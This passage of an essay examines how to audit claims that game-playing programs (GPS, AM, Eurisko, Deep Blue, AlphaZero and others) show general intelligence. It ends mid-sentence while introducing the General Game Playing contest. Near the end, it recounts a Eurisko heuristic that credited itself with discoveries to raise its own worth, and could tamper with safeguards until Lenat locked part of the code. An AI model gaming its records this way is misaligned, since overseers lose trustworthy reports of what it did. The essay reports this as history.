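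The skill claim therefore shrinks to something like "beats novices, and once beat a decent local player". E's company says that E beat the best human players in public, and the Nealey game is a reason to check who those players were. But Samuel's claim about his technique held up well. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a related learning rule and self-play to train a backgammon program to nearly the level of the best humans, and AlphaZero was trained with a method from the same family, though people had to write a new program each time. An auditor who looked only at the eight lost games would have dismissed one of the field's most productive ideas.

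### A chess planner that scheduled repairs

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and an electrical engineer, also expected a chess method to apply outside chess. *Winning strategies for robotic wars* recounts that his project in Moscow, PIONEER, aimed to discover and formalise how the strongest players solve chess problems almost without search, and then to apply the theory to complex search problems in other fields. Boris Stilman worked on the project for 16 years and went on to develop the theory for military uses.

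PIONEER's chess program never got far enough to test. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Botvinnik published its results on selected positions, but it never played a complete game in public. In an interview reproduced in an online discussion among Vardi, d'Arcy, Collier and others, Botvinnik explained that the code ran to about 60,000 lines and contained too many errors for the program to play. He said its programmers did not play chess and had sixteen hours of computer time a week, while a single analysis could take six or seven hours.

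In the same discussion, a reviewer at Carnegie Mellon University is scathing about Botvinnik's book. An earlier book by Botvinnik had set 60 problems that a machine champion should be able to solve, and the new one presented analyses of two of the easier ones and one other position. The reviewer thought someone had tidied the analyses by hand. The analyses included illegal moves and left out moves that the program's stated rules should have made it examine, and the book did not explain why some lines went deeper than others. Another participant, Michael Collier, remembered the program as competitive with the brute-force programs of its day, but he said he was working from memory, and Botvinnik's own account contradicts him.

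The method's first practical success was in scheduling repairs for a power system. In the preface to *Computers in chess* (1984), Botvinnik explains that his group worked at an institute for electrical energy, which asked it to plan repairs to power-station equipment, a job technicians had been doing without computers. The chess program was still incomplete after ten years, but the group took only a few months to finish PIONEER-2, which produced a monthly repair schedule for the power system of central Russia. In October 1980 a medium-speed computer took 40 seconds to construct a plan. Reznitskii and Shtilman (1983), in *The pioner method in computer-aided scheduling of power facility maintenance*, say that the method turns a very large search into an essentially analytical problem.

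Botvinnik took the schedule as validation of the method. It is evidence for a technique claim, though an odd sort, because the method had transferred from a game it could not yet play. Botvinnik's explanation of why scheduling took months when chess had taken ten years was that the method was sound and the chess work lacked machine time. Another explanation is that monthly scheduling is a much easier problem, on which many methods would have done well. The forty-second figure measures speed and can't distinguish between these explanations. A comparison with an ordinary scheduling program on the same data could, as could a list of the code and ideas that the two PIONEER programs shared. Neither program supports a generality claim, since the team wrote each one for its own task.

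### Hofstadter's forecast and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter turned the idea behind the 1958 statement into a forecast that no program limited to chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and a temperament to match, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. A narrow program that beat everyone would refute this, and IBM's Deep Blue came close enough when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. A year earlier, after a first match that Kasparov won, the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already considered the prediction "thoroughly disproved" by a machine that could beat almost anyone, as he wrote in *Retrospective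 Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Deep Blue could only generate excellent moves. It couldn't determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or explain what checkmate is.

Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won the first match by stepping back from the game, working out the machine's weaknesses and steering play toward them. Davis argued that a reasoner who can do that has adaptive powers far beyond those of one who can't, even if some later program wins at chess. A later program beat Kasparov the next year despite his ability to abstract, so Davis's point has to be about what such a reasoner can do outside chess, which no chess match could test. Hofstadter himself lost interest in the result. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, because its play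 doesn't show anything about how people play.

IBM's engineers claimed little more than skill for Deep Blue. A 1997 text in Humanist's *Deep Blue and human intelligence* quotes Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team as saying there was "no psychology at work" in the machine, and calls it less intelligent than the stupidest person. The public argument was over whether Deep Blue was thinking at all when it played chess.

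Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, argued that Deep Blue does think about chess, and compared denying this to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that the year before he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He agreed with the sceptics that Deep Blue was too narrow to be very intelligent, but rejected their usual argument that grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences of moves a second. In a passage quoted in Afflictor's *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think Is Like Saying An Airplane*, he asked how they knew, since people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their own minds. He suspected that grandmasters do search differently, but thought their method would look just as mechanical if a computer carried it out.

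The comparison with the aeroplane is a good answer to people who demand that machines use human methods. It does not help E's company, and McDermott did not intend it to. Flying is only one ability, and a machine can think about chess in McDermott's sense without being able to think about anything else. He accepts the skill claim in full, and even calls the skill thinking, but rejects the generality claim.

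John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to how chess was being used in AI research. Researchers had long called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is easy to experiment on. McCarthy (1989) wrote that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like a sport and a business. In a remark quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, he compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies to win races. The machine Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, but it used millions of times as much computation as its opponent. After the 1997 match, he described the computer's victory in *AI as Sport* (1997) as the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". He wanted tournaments that severely limited computation, so that programs would win through better ideas rather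 than faster machines.

McCarthy's complaint about incentives bears directly on the technique claim, because if teams can win by building faster hardware, their wins are weak evidence for their methods. Limiting computation would make a win more informative. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes priors and experience into account for a similar reason. Still, fast search with a hand-tuned evaluation became a very effective method for chess, one that Newell, Shaw and Simon had mentioned and set aside.

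### AlphaZero and the word "general"

In response to the criticism of Deep Blue, DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, argued that the program's intelligence belonged to its programmers, while a system that learns for itself could be a step towards AGI. *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* (Tsang, 2017) reports this argument and lists what people gave AlphaGo: expert advice, the choice of variables, the design of two neural networks, and about 30 million positions from professional games. AlphaGo Zero then learned without the professional games and with one network instead of two, and became stronger than the earlier versions. This gave Hassabis's argument some support, because people had to supply less.

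AlphaZero extended this to chess and shogi, with a separately trained network for each game. Plaat describes the whole history as a progression from narrow intelligence "towards somewhat more general intelligence". In this account, the methods become more general, from ones that need expert knowledge of one game to ones that teach themselves.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's description of its programs as starting "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. The programs were built with the rules, a tree search, and a network suited to board games because it looked for the same local patterns everywhere on the board. The Go version also exploited the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. Marcus favored building more structure into AI, and wanted developers to acknowledge the structure they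 had built in.

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, removed the rules from this list. It learned its own model of how a game unfolds and searched with that instead of with a copy of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also did very well on 57 Atari video games. This strengthens the claim that the technique is general, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game and kept the tree search.

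Tsang's objections concern how much Go differs from other problems. In Go the inputs are the contents of 361 points and the aim is to win. A doctor making a diagnosis must first choose which tests to run to get any inputs, and each test costs money and causes discomfort. The doctor then has to balance accuracy, cost and comfort, and the patient may have preferences too. Go also has two players who take turns, with nothing hidden and one player's gain equal to the other's loss. Tsang calls AlphaGo a "small, though exciting and significant" step towards AGI.

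In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is Enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger still has to see, remember where it buried its nuts, plan for winter and deal with rival squirrels. An agent with one simple goal in a rich enough environment would likewise need such abilities, and might acquire them by learning to get more reward. They suggest that this could be a route to AGI. One of their main examples is AlphaZero, which was trained only to win and acquired a great deal of chess and Go knowledge in the process.

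The example supports part of the hypothesis, since training on wins produced the abilities that winning at Go requires. But Go does not require language or any memory of where things are buried, and AlphaZero acquired neither. Getting from there to general intelligence requires an environment that demands nearly every ability, and an agent that can learn in it within a feasible amount of time. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that they offer no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* that a single number poorly summarizes several conflicting aims, which is the difficulty Tsang had raised about diagnosis. The missing guarantee matters more to an auditor than this objection, because an agent that needs billions of games for each new skill may eventually earn the reward and still score badly on Chollet's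 measure.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised claims like these for nearly fifty years, starting with the ten-year predictions. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called their common error the first-step fallacy, crediting the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Researchers get a program to do something in a restricted setting and call it a first step towards general intelligence. This assumes that a continuous path leads from one to the other, so that any improvement, however small, is progress along it. Dreyfus quotes his brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

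Dreyfus thought that progress in games would not lead to general AI, because no amount of it would help a program work out which facts are relevant. That is much of the problem in everyday life, but in a game someone has already settled it. A chess program never has to find out that the position of the king matters and the colour of the felt on the pieces' bases does not.

The best evidence against him is that search and self-play did leave the games. In 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which uses a version of AlphaZero to look for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. Mathematicians can write the task itself as a three-dimensional grid of numbers, a tensor *T*, which records which products of entries contribute to which entry of the answer. Any method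 that uses *R* multiplications corresponds to a way of splitting *T* into *R* simple pieces:

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

For each multiplication, the list *u* specifies which entries of the first matrix to combine, *v* does the same for the second matrix, and *w* specifies where the product goes in the answer. DeepMind's researchers turned the search for these lists into a one-player game. On each move, the program chooses *u*, *v* and *w* and subtracts the resulting piece from what is left of *T*. The game ends when nothing is left. Each move loses a point, so the highest-scoring game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. For two 4×4 matrices, the usual method takes 64 multiplications, and Strassen's, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also improved on the best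 known methods for several other sizes in ordinary arithmetic.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, treats mathematical proof in a similar way, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system solved the geometry problem, and together they reached the score of a silver medallist. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

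| | AlphaZero at chess | AlphaTensor | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The board | What is left of the tensor | The statements still to prove |
| Move | A legal chess move | Three lists of numbers | A proof step in Lean |
| Success | Checkmate | Nothing left, in few moves | Lean accepts the proof |
| What people prepared for the new problem | The rules and a way of encoding the board | The game itself, a new network design, and artificial examples with known solutions | A language model with prior training, and millions of problems that another model translated into Lean |

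These results refute a strong reading of Dreyfus, on which methods from games are good only for games. They are the best support in the record for a technique claim, better than AlphaZero's move from Go to chess, because mathematicians cared about the new problems before anyone made games of them. Dreyfus's charge of a first-step fallacy survives on a narrower reading. In each column of the table, the position is exact and a computer can check success without error. DeepMind's researchers found or built a setting in which what matters was already settled. Dreyfus said the programs were not deciding what matters, and in these cases people mostly did that for them, so neither system supports a generality claim.

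A weakness of Dreyfus's argument is that it gives no way to tell, at the time, whether a program is a first step or a dead end. Samuel's program looked like a dead end in 1966. It is a fallacy to infer from a program's success that one is on the path to general AI, but someone who makes that inference may still turn out to be right.

E's company could support its claim that E is a step toward general AI by publishing what its engineers had to do for each new problem. If that list gets shorter as the problems get less like the game E was built for, the company has an argument. DeepMind's engineers had to do very little to move from Go to chess, but much more for matrix multiplication and proofs. AlphaProof complicates this comparison because a model translated its training problems into formal language. A system that could turn an unfamiliar problem into a game by itself would be doing some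 of what Dreyfus thought games left out.

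## Reading the program and its records: GPS, AM, Eurisko and Deep Blue

E's engineers will have named the parts of their program, and the "reasoning core" in the announcement may be just one of those names. Drew McDermott, who later defended the view that Deep Blue thinks about chess, warned against treating such names as evidence in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he called them "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is likely to fool himself before he fools anyone else. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell brought the phrase back into discussion in 2025 and 2026.

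McDermott's remedy is to give the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then try to convince somebody that G0034 does some of the work of understanding. Alternatively, the programmer can name the part after what it visibly does. Applied to an invented listing of E's code, the second method might give this:

| Name in E's code | What the code does | Plain name |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningCore | Looks twelve moves ahead with alpha-beta pruning | Pruned search |
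| Intuition | Finds the position in a file of 40,000 opening moves | Opening table |
| SituationalUnderstanding | Adds up sixty weighted features of the board | Weighted sum |

With the plain names, the announcement becomes "E won because of its pruned search". That may well be true, but it is no reason to expect that E could learn another game.

Almost any mechanism sounds unimpressive when someone describes it step by step, as McDermott himself later pointed out about grandmasters. So the renaming cannot show that G0034 lacks understanding. It removes the evidence that came from the name, and the company then has to produce other evidence.

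His paper ridicules two other bad habits, and he admits to all three himself, as Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. One is treating a list of the faults in version I of a program as if it were a working version II. An auditor of E should give no credit for what the company says the next release will fix.

### GPS and its eleven tasks

One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Simon had mentioned in his 1957 speech. McDermott thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon should have called the program the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

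GPS works by means-ends analysis. It compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for an operator (an allowed action) that tends to reduce that type of difference. If it can't apply the operator yet, its new goal is to make the operator applicable. *General Problem Solver*, a page on a site about theories of instruction, traces the method on a small logic problem in which GPS has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using only a fixed list of rules.

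1. GPS notices that R is on the wrong side. The table links differences of position to the rule for swapping sides, and the swap gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The left-hand parts now differ in their connective, since one has "if … then" where the other has "or". The table offers several rules that change connectives. GPS tries one that doesn't fit an "if … then" statement. To use it, GPS would first have to change the connective, which is no easier than the problem it already has, so it gives up on that rule.
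3. Another rule allows "if not P, then Q" to become "P or Q". This gives "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS swaps them and has reached the goal.

None of these steps depends on logic, so the method is general in the same sense as minimax. The knowledge of logic is in the rules, the list of differences and the table. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes the program as meant to solve problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area".

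George Ernst and Newell tested how far the method would stretch in their book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They gave the program eleven tasks:

- puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, the missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river, and measuring out water with two jugs
- integration in calculus
- proving a theorem in logic
- parsing a sentence
- continuing a series of letters

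One of the puzzles was to find a walk that crosses each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, but GPS could only keep searching for one.

For each task, somebody had to give GPS the starting situation, the goal, the operators and the conditions for using them, along with the differences to look for, ranked by how hard they were to remove. This ranking can contain most of the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Ernst and Newell ranked the differences by disk size, so GPS always worked on getting the largest misplaced disk to its target peg and cleared smaller ones out of its way. Anybody who knows to do that has nearly solved the puzzle, so in Chollet's terms the ranking is a large prior.

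GPS also did poorly at the harder end of each subject. It solved a couple of short integrals, whereas SAINT, which James Slagle wrote at MIT for integration alone, had solved 84 of 86 problems in 1961, most of them from MIT's first-year examinations. Ernst and Newell openly acknowledged that they had traded power for generality. To widen the range of tasks, they had to rebuild the way GPS represented situations, although its problem-solving method stayed much the same.

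A critic of GPS could establish all of this from publications. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, described the internal structure of an earlier version in detail, and the 1969 book set out what people had supplied for each task. That record supports a modest technique claim about small, exactly stated problems, but not a generality claim, because GPS never had to work out the differences for itself.

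### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford, produced more exciting results. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes how the program began with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and arrived at the theorem that every number factors into primes in only one way.

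AM stored each concept as a record with spaces for a definition, examples, generalisations and an estimate of its worth. About 250 heuristics proposed things to do with the concepts, such as generalising one that had proved very useful. An agenda listed these small tasks in order of priority, each with the reasons for doing it. AM took the top task, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, added any new tasks to the agenda and began again. In his thesis, Lenat presented this loop as the program's whole control structure.

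Much of what AM produced was worthless. It once combined the test for whether two things are equal with the operation of adding a member to a set, which gave an operation that compares two things and puts the answer, true or false, into a third. One of its better results was a use for Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. With angles of 0, 1 and every prime number of degrees up to 180, one can make any angle in that range to within a degree by adding two of them.

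Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that AI researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly what was in them, and used AM as their illustration. They found gaps between the thesis and the program it described. They had to guess at some of the details from the thesis, and Lenat, who answered the criticism before it appeared in print, confirmed that they had guessed correctly. He conceded several points:

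- The thesis listed over 240 separate heuristics. In the code he had often merged two or three into one lump, so there were really about 150, some of them very large.
- The list left out the opening conditions of many rules, to save repetition.
- Some rules applied only "after trying" something else, which the simple loop did not seem to allow. AM in fact ran the relevant rules twice over and kept a trace of what they had done.

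Lenat maintained that the loop was as he had described it and that only the rules were complicated. His concession about the rules matters most to an auditor, because a program in which a short general loop runs 150 pieces of hand-written code is mostly hand-written.

He also said that the passages Ritchie and Hanna found obscure were about what made AM work, which was writing and testing tiny programs in the language Lisp. Lenat and Brown based their explanation of AM on this point in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored the definition of a mathematical concept as a short Lisp program that answers true or false. The definition of "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. To generalise it, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code. The new program checks for a list of lists, a sensible concept that AM reached without knowing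 anything about lists or sets. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM was really exploring the space of small Lisp programs. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so a small change to a short program about sets often gives another meaningful program about sets. He says this makes AM's success look more like a fluke. As the definitions grew from two lines to half a page, random changes stopped producing anything useful.

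Lenat had also given AM the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Because bags are a natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic, he came to think that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance.

Lenat and Brown's explanation is good evidence because Lenat had tested one of its predictions. If the heuristics were the source of AM's power, they should have worked on other subjects. Lenat applied them to heuristics themselves so that the program could discover new ones, but "time after time, the results were terrible". The rules were long pieces of Lisp, and changing a long piece of Lisp usually breaks it. He spent about six years designing a notation that split each rule into pieces of around three lines, after which the same operations began to produce sensible variations again. The technique carried over to a new subject only after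 people had rebuilt the notation to suit it.

Other researchers made little further progress. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed likely to lead to super-mathematicians, but none had appeared. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from AM*, noted that little later work had built on AM's apparent breakthrough and that it was hard to replicate or extend.

### Eurisko's fleets

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, used the new notation and could invent heuristics as well as concepts. Its best-known success came at a national tournament of the war game Traveller, where each player had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and fleet design mostly decided the battles. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, which had six elimination rounds, in July 1981. Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or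 seen it played.

Most entrants brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had reached a similar design with a mathematical model, and Lenat's starting design for Eurisko was close to it. Eurisko varied the design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new, and tried to extract a rule from the result. It ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missile weapons. In a typical battle the enemy sank about fifteen of these in the first exchange and lost five of its own. After four exchanges Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

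The fleet also contained a tiny, unarmoured boat, so agile that no normal ship could hit it. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat in an otherwise weak fleet survived round after round. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko began to lose, it could leave the boat in front, withdraw and repair everything else, and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

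For 1982 the organisers changed the rules, among other things by forbidding repairs, and Eurisko won again with very fast ships that had no armour. Many of its 1981 designs were now useless, but a general rule it had formed still applied: in this game, choose a nearly extreme design but not quite the most extreme one. (A popular retelling has Eurisko winning in 1982 by sinking its own damaged ships. Lenat's account of that year contains nothing of the kind.)

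Lenat was unusually frank in his report about how much of this was his own work. He had added by hand 146 concepts about the game and three heuristics for managing the simulations. Eurisko then ran for 1,300 hours on personal Lisp machines. About every twelve hours, Lenat reviewed its output, removed the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he liked, which amounts to roughly a hundred rounds of human selection. He divided the credit "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko and added that neither could have won alone.

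He doesn't explain how he reached those percentages, and there may be no good way to calculate them. In his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some of them and spotted errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. Another auditor could split the credit 20/80 or 80/20 from the same facts. The number of rounds of selection, a hundred or so, is more useful because someone can vary it and see what happens to the fleets.

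Lenat also says that the discoveries were loopholes with little application to real ships. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number of people on board to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect. Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, because human designers kept to rules that work in real life. The wins are strong evidence of skill at the game, but much weaker evidence that Eurisko could reason about navies, or about anything that has no rulebook to search for gaps.

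Eurisko's results elsewhere were mixed. It found useful devices for three-dimensional computer chips, with a Stanford professor as adviser. But it discovered no powerful new heuristics in elementary mathematics and never became very good at Go.

### The missing code

For about forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check much of this. In his thesis he invited readers to "steal" AM and gave the file names, but he guarded Eurisko's code closely and said in later decades that he had kept no copy of either program.

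In November 2023, a few months after Doug Lenat's death, a programmer searched for the file names in his thesis. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files turned up in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive. They included AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller.

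AM and Eurisko need Interlisp, a 1970s version of Lisp. Volunteers have been reviving it, and Sengul (2024) describes them as original developers, former users and computing historians. Another programmer soon had Eurisko running on their system with almost no changes. His instructions, seveno4's *EURISKO*, are a few lines long.

That shows that the program existed and that it runs, but not whether it could have designed the winning fleets on its own. Neither programmer reports rerunning the Traveller work. A former colleague of Lenat's has also pointed out that Lenat kept his working system for years as a saved copy of the memory of a machine at Xerox, and that copy almost certainly no longer exists. The Stanford files may therefore differ from the version used for the tournaments. Someone could still give the recovered program the 1981 rules and Lenat's starting fleet, let it run without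 help for the equivalent of 1,300 hours on a 1981 machine, and see whether it finds anything like the 96 ships. A modern computer would need far less time.

### Deep Blue's logs

The argument over access to Deep Blue's records took place in public, during its May 1997 match against Kasparov. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. At move 36 of the second game, he expected the machine to invade with its queen and win pawns, as chess programs of the day generally would. Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead, and on the next move put its bishop on e4, which shut down his chances of a counterattack. Kasparov thought the moves looked human and suspected that a grandmaster had intervened. He compared the game to Maradona's "hand of God" goal and demanded the logs, the printed record of the machine's analysis.

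IBM declined to give Kasparov the logs during the match but put logs of the games on its website afterward. The log for move 36 fits an ordinary explanation. Deep Blue at first rated the queen move highest, but its estimate of the resulting position fell as it searched deeper. This drop made the program take extra time, during which it found the pawn exchange.

A log is limited evidence when the accused party wrote it and released it late. Anyone who believed that IBM had cheated could also believe that it had edited the file. A rerun on the same machine, from the same position and with a neutral observer, would have been better evidence, but IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, and its two cabinets went to museums. Kasparov withdrew his suspicion in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), after going through the games with modern engines. He also thought less of his own play and of Deep Blue's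 than he had at the time.

Logs can also show that a move was less impressive than it seemed. Near the end of the first game, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov's side took it as a sign that the machine had seen defeat coming more than twenty moves ahead. Murray Campbell of IBM's team told Silver that a bug had kept the program from choosing a move, so it had played one at random.

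People did help Deep Blue, though not in the way Kasparov suspected, and the match rules allowed it. The team could adjust the program between games, and several grandmasters worked on its opening moves. In the deciding sixth game, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight on its eighth move and won quickly. Miguel Illescas, one of those grandmasters, said in a 2009 interview that the team had entered that move on the morning of the game.

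### What IBM's engineers disclosed

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes Deep Blue's hardware. The machine that played the 1997 rematch contained 480 custom chess chips. The team had heavily revised the chip since the 1996 match, so evidence from that match is about a different machine. Each chip generated moves, evaluated positions and ran its own part of the search, so an auditor who read only Deep Blue's software would have missed much of its chess knowledge.

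A fuller account followed in Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, which a journal published in 2002. It credits the win to several things at once:

- the chip
- a parallel system that divided the search among many processors
- search extensions, which look further ahead along forcing lines of play
- a complex evaluation function
- a database of grandmaster games

Lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Deep Blue*, describe 30 computers with 16 chips each, every chip able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In practice the whole machine examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, because the chips were often waiting for work or duplicating it.

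Campbell and his co-authors also disclosed how much chess knowledge people had built into Deep Blue. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and people had chosen and tuned most of them by hand. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a larger file summarised 700,000 games. Other tables gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces.

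This is enough to decide the generality claim, which nobody at IBM had made, without running the program. Without the chess chip and the tables, all that remains of Deep Blue is a very fast way to divide a search among processors. The same paper also partly clears up the dispute about move 36, since it describes the rule that gave Deep Blue extra time when its preferred move lost value. If IBM had published that rule and the logs before the match ended, Kasparov would have had much less reason to be suspicious.

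### A procedure for reading code

For a program that people wrote by hand, these cases suggest four jobs for an auditor, and E can serve as the example again.

1. **List what people supplied.** The auditor goes through E's code and data and records each rule, table and feature, who added it and when. Eurisko made this fairly easy, because each of its concepts carried the name of its creator and the time of creation. The entry for the energy gun, a weapon in Traveller, names Lenat and 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament.
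2. **Separate the mechanism from the tables.** The auditor renames the parts after what they do, then takes out everything that mentions E's home game. If the company says that the rest is general, an outside programmer can connect it to a second game and keep a record of the hours and the new code this takes. For GPS the additions were short but contained much of the solution.
3. **Count human interventions.** These include changes between matches, selection among the program's results, and restarts after something went wrong. The auditor should ask for the discarded runs as well. A company that ran E two hundred times and published the best result has done some of the choosing itself.
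4. **Rerun the claims.** Someone other than the maker starts E from a recorded state on another machine and checks whether it reproduces the published games. Then they run it without the part that is supposed to be responsible. In a simulation of biological evolution, Lenat found that Eurisko made almost no progress with random mutations and progressed quickly when its heuristics guided them. He didn't report a similar comparison for the fleets. He thought random search unlikely to succeed there, which is plausible, but he could have tried it.

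The program's own records need checking too. One of the first heuristics Eurisko invented soon had nearly the highest worth the program could assign. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it, but he eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could alter the program's code, they could also tamper with any safeguard he wrote, so he finally made a small part of the code impossible for them to change. An auditor who had relied on Eurisko's records before then would have credited the heuristic with discoveries it hadn't made.

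### Why learned weights are different

Most of this procedure depends on people having written the program in pieces that others can read. AlphaZero's network consists of millions of numbers that training adjusted together. No line in it gives a queen 900 points, and no programmer named any of the numbers. If the auditor deletes a thousand of them, the program may play slightly worse at everything, whereas removing an opening book mainly affects how a program plays the opening.

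The list of what people supplied to AlphaZero is short enough that Marcus could go through it in an article. The list for a language model includes a large part of the text on the internet, and no reader could say which sentences taught the model to play a particular opening. The mechanism and the tables are also no longer in separate files, since the same weights may store facts about a game and do whatever reasoning the model does about it.

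The auditor can still do two of the jobs in part. One is counting human interventions, such as the ratings people gave to a model's answers and the training runs that engineers abandoned, if the company kept records. The other is rerunning the program. Rerunning the finished model takes little compute, but rerunning its training usually takes a lot, and few auditors have hardware on the scale that AlphaZero needed.

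The harness is ordinary code, so the whole procedure still applies to it. An auditor who reads it for an afternoon can find out whether it calls a conventional chess program. To find out what the weights contribute, researchers have to experiment on the network's internal activity or test the system on a game that nobody could have prepared it for.

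## Testing a system on games it has never seen

In the early 1990s Barney Pell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, proposed that researchers stop judging programs on games their makers had studied. Tournaments were based on the assumption that a program that thinks better will win more games. Pell (1992) objected in *METAGAME* that the programmer usually does the thinking.

He asked readers to imagine a researcher who will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for each game the program wins against strong players. If the game is chess, experts can tell him to use Deep Thought, the leading chess program of the day. For an unfamiliar game they can recommend fast alpha-beta search, but he has to find the features for the evaluation function himself. Learning programs wouldn't help him much either, because most of them improved by watching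 or playing good players. Pell doubted that two novice programs could teach each other chess, since neither would ever bring a pawn safely across the board and find out what it was worth. (AlphaZero later proved him wrong about this, although it took some 44 million games.)

Pell proposed instead giving programs the rules of new games at the tournament itself. A public computer program would generate the games from a class known in advance, such as chess-like games. He preferred a generator to human designers because their inventiveness would be an unknown factor in the experiment. He suggested 24 hours for analysis, 20 minutes for each game and 3 minutes between games. Others had already written general programs, and Chess Programming Wiki's *General Game Playing* lists one by Jacques Pitrat from 1968. Pell contributed the argument that unfamiliar games were the right test.

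Pell's program, METAGAMER, played chess-like games from general principles. *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) reports that the program's knowledge proved useful on games he had not known in advance. It also reports that, at chess and checkers, METAGAMER worked out some strategies that programmers normally code by hand.

### The General Game Playing contest

A regular contest along these lines began in 2005, at the annual conference of the AAAI, an American association for AI research. Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University organised it, and nine teams entered. The organisers wrote the rules in a formal language based on logic, so that a program could read them without human help. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the rule about where a player may move is

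`legal(Y, mark(M, N)) <= true(cell(M, N, b)) & true(control(Y))`

which means that player Y may mark the cell in row M and column N if that cell is blank and it is Y's turn. Similar rules define the starting position, the effect of each move, the end of the game and each player's score, from 0 to 100.

A match runs as follows:

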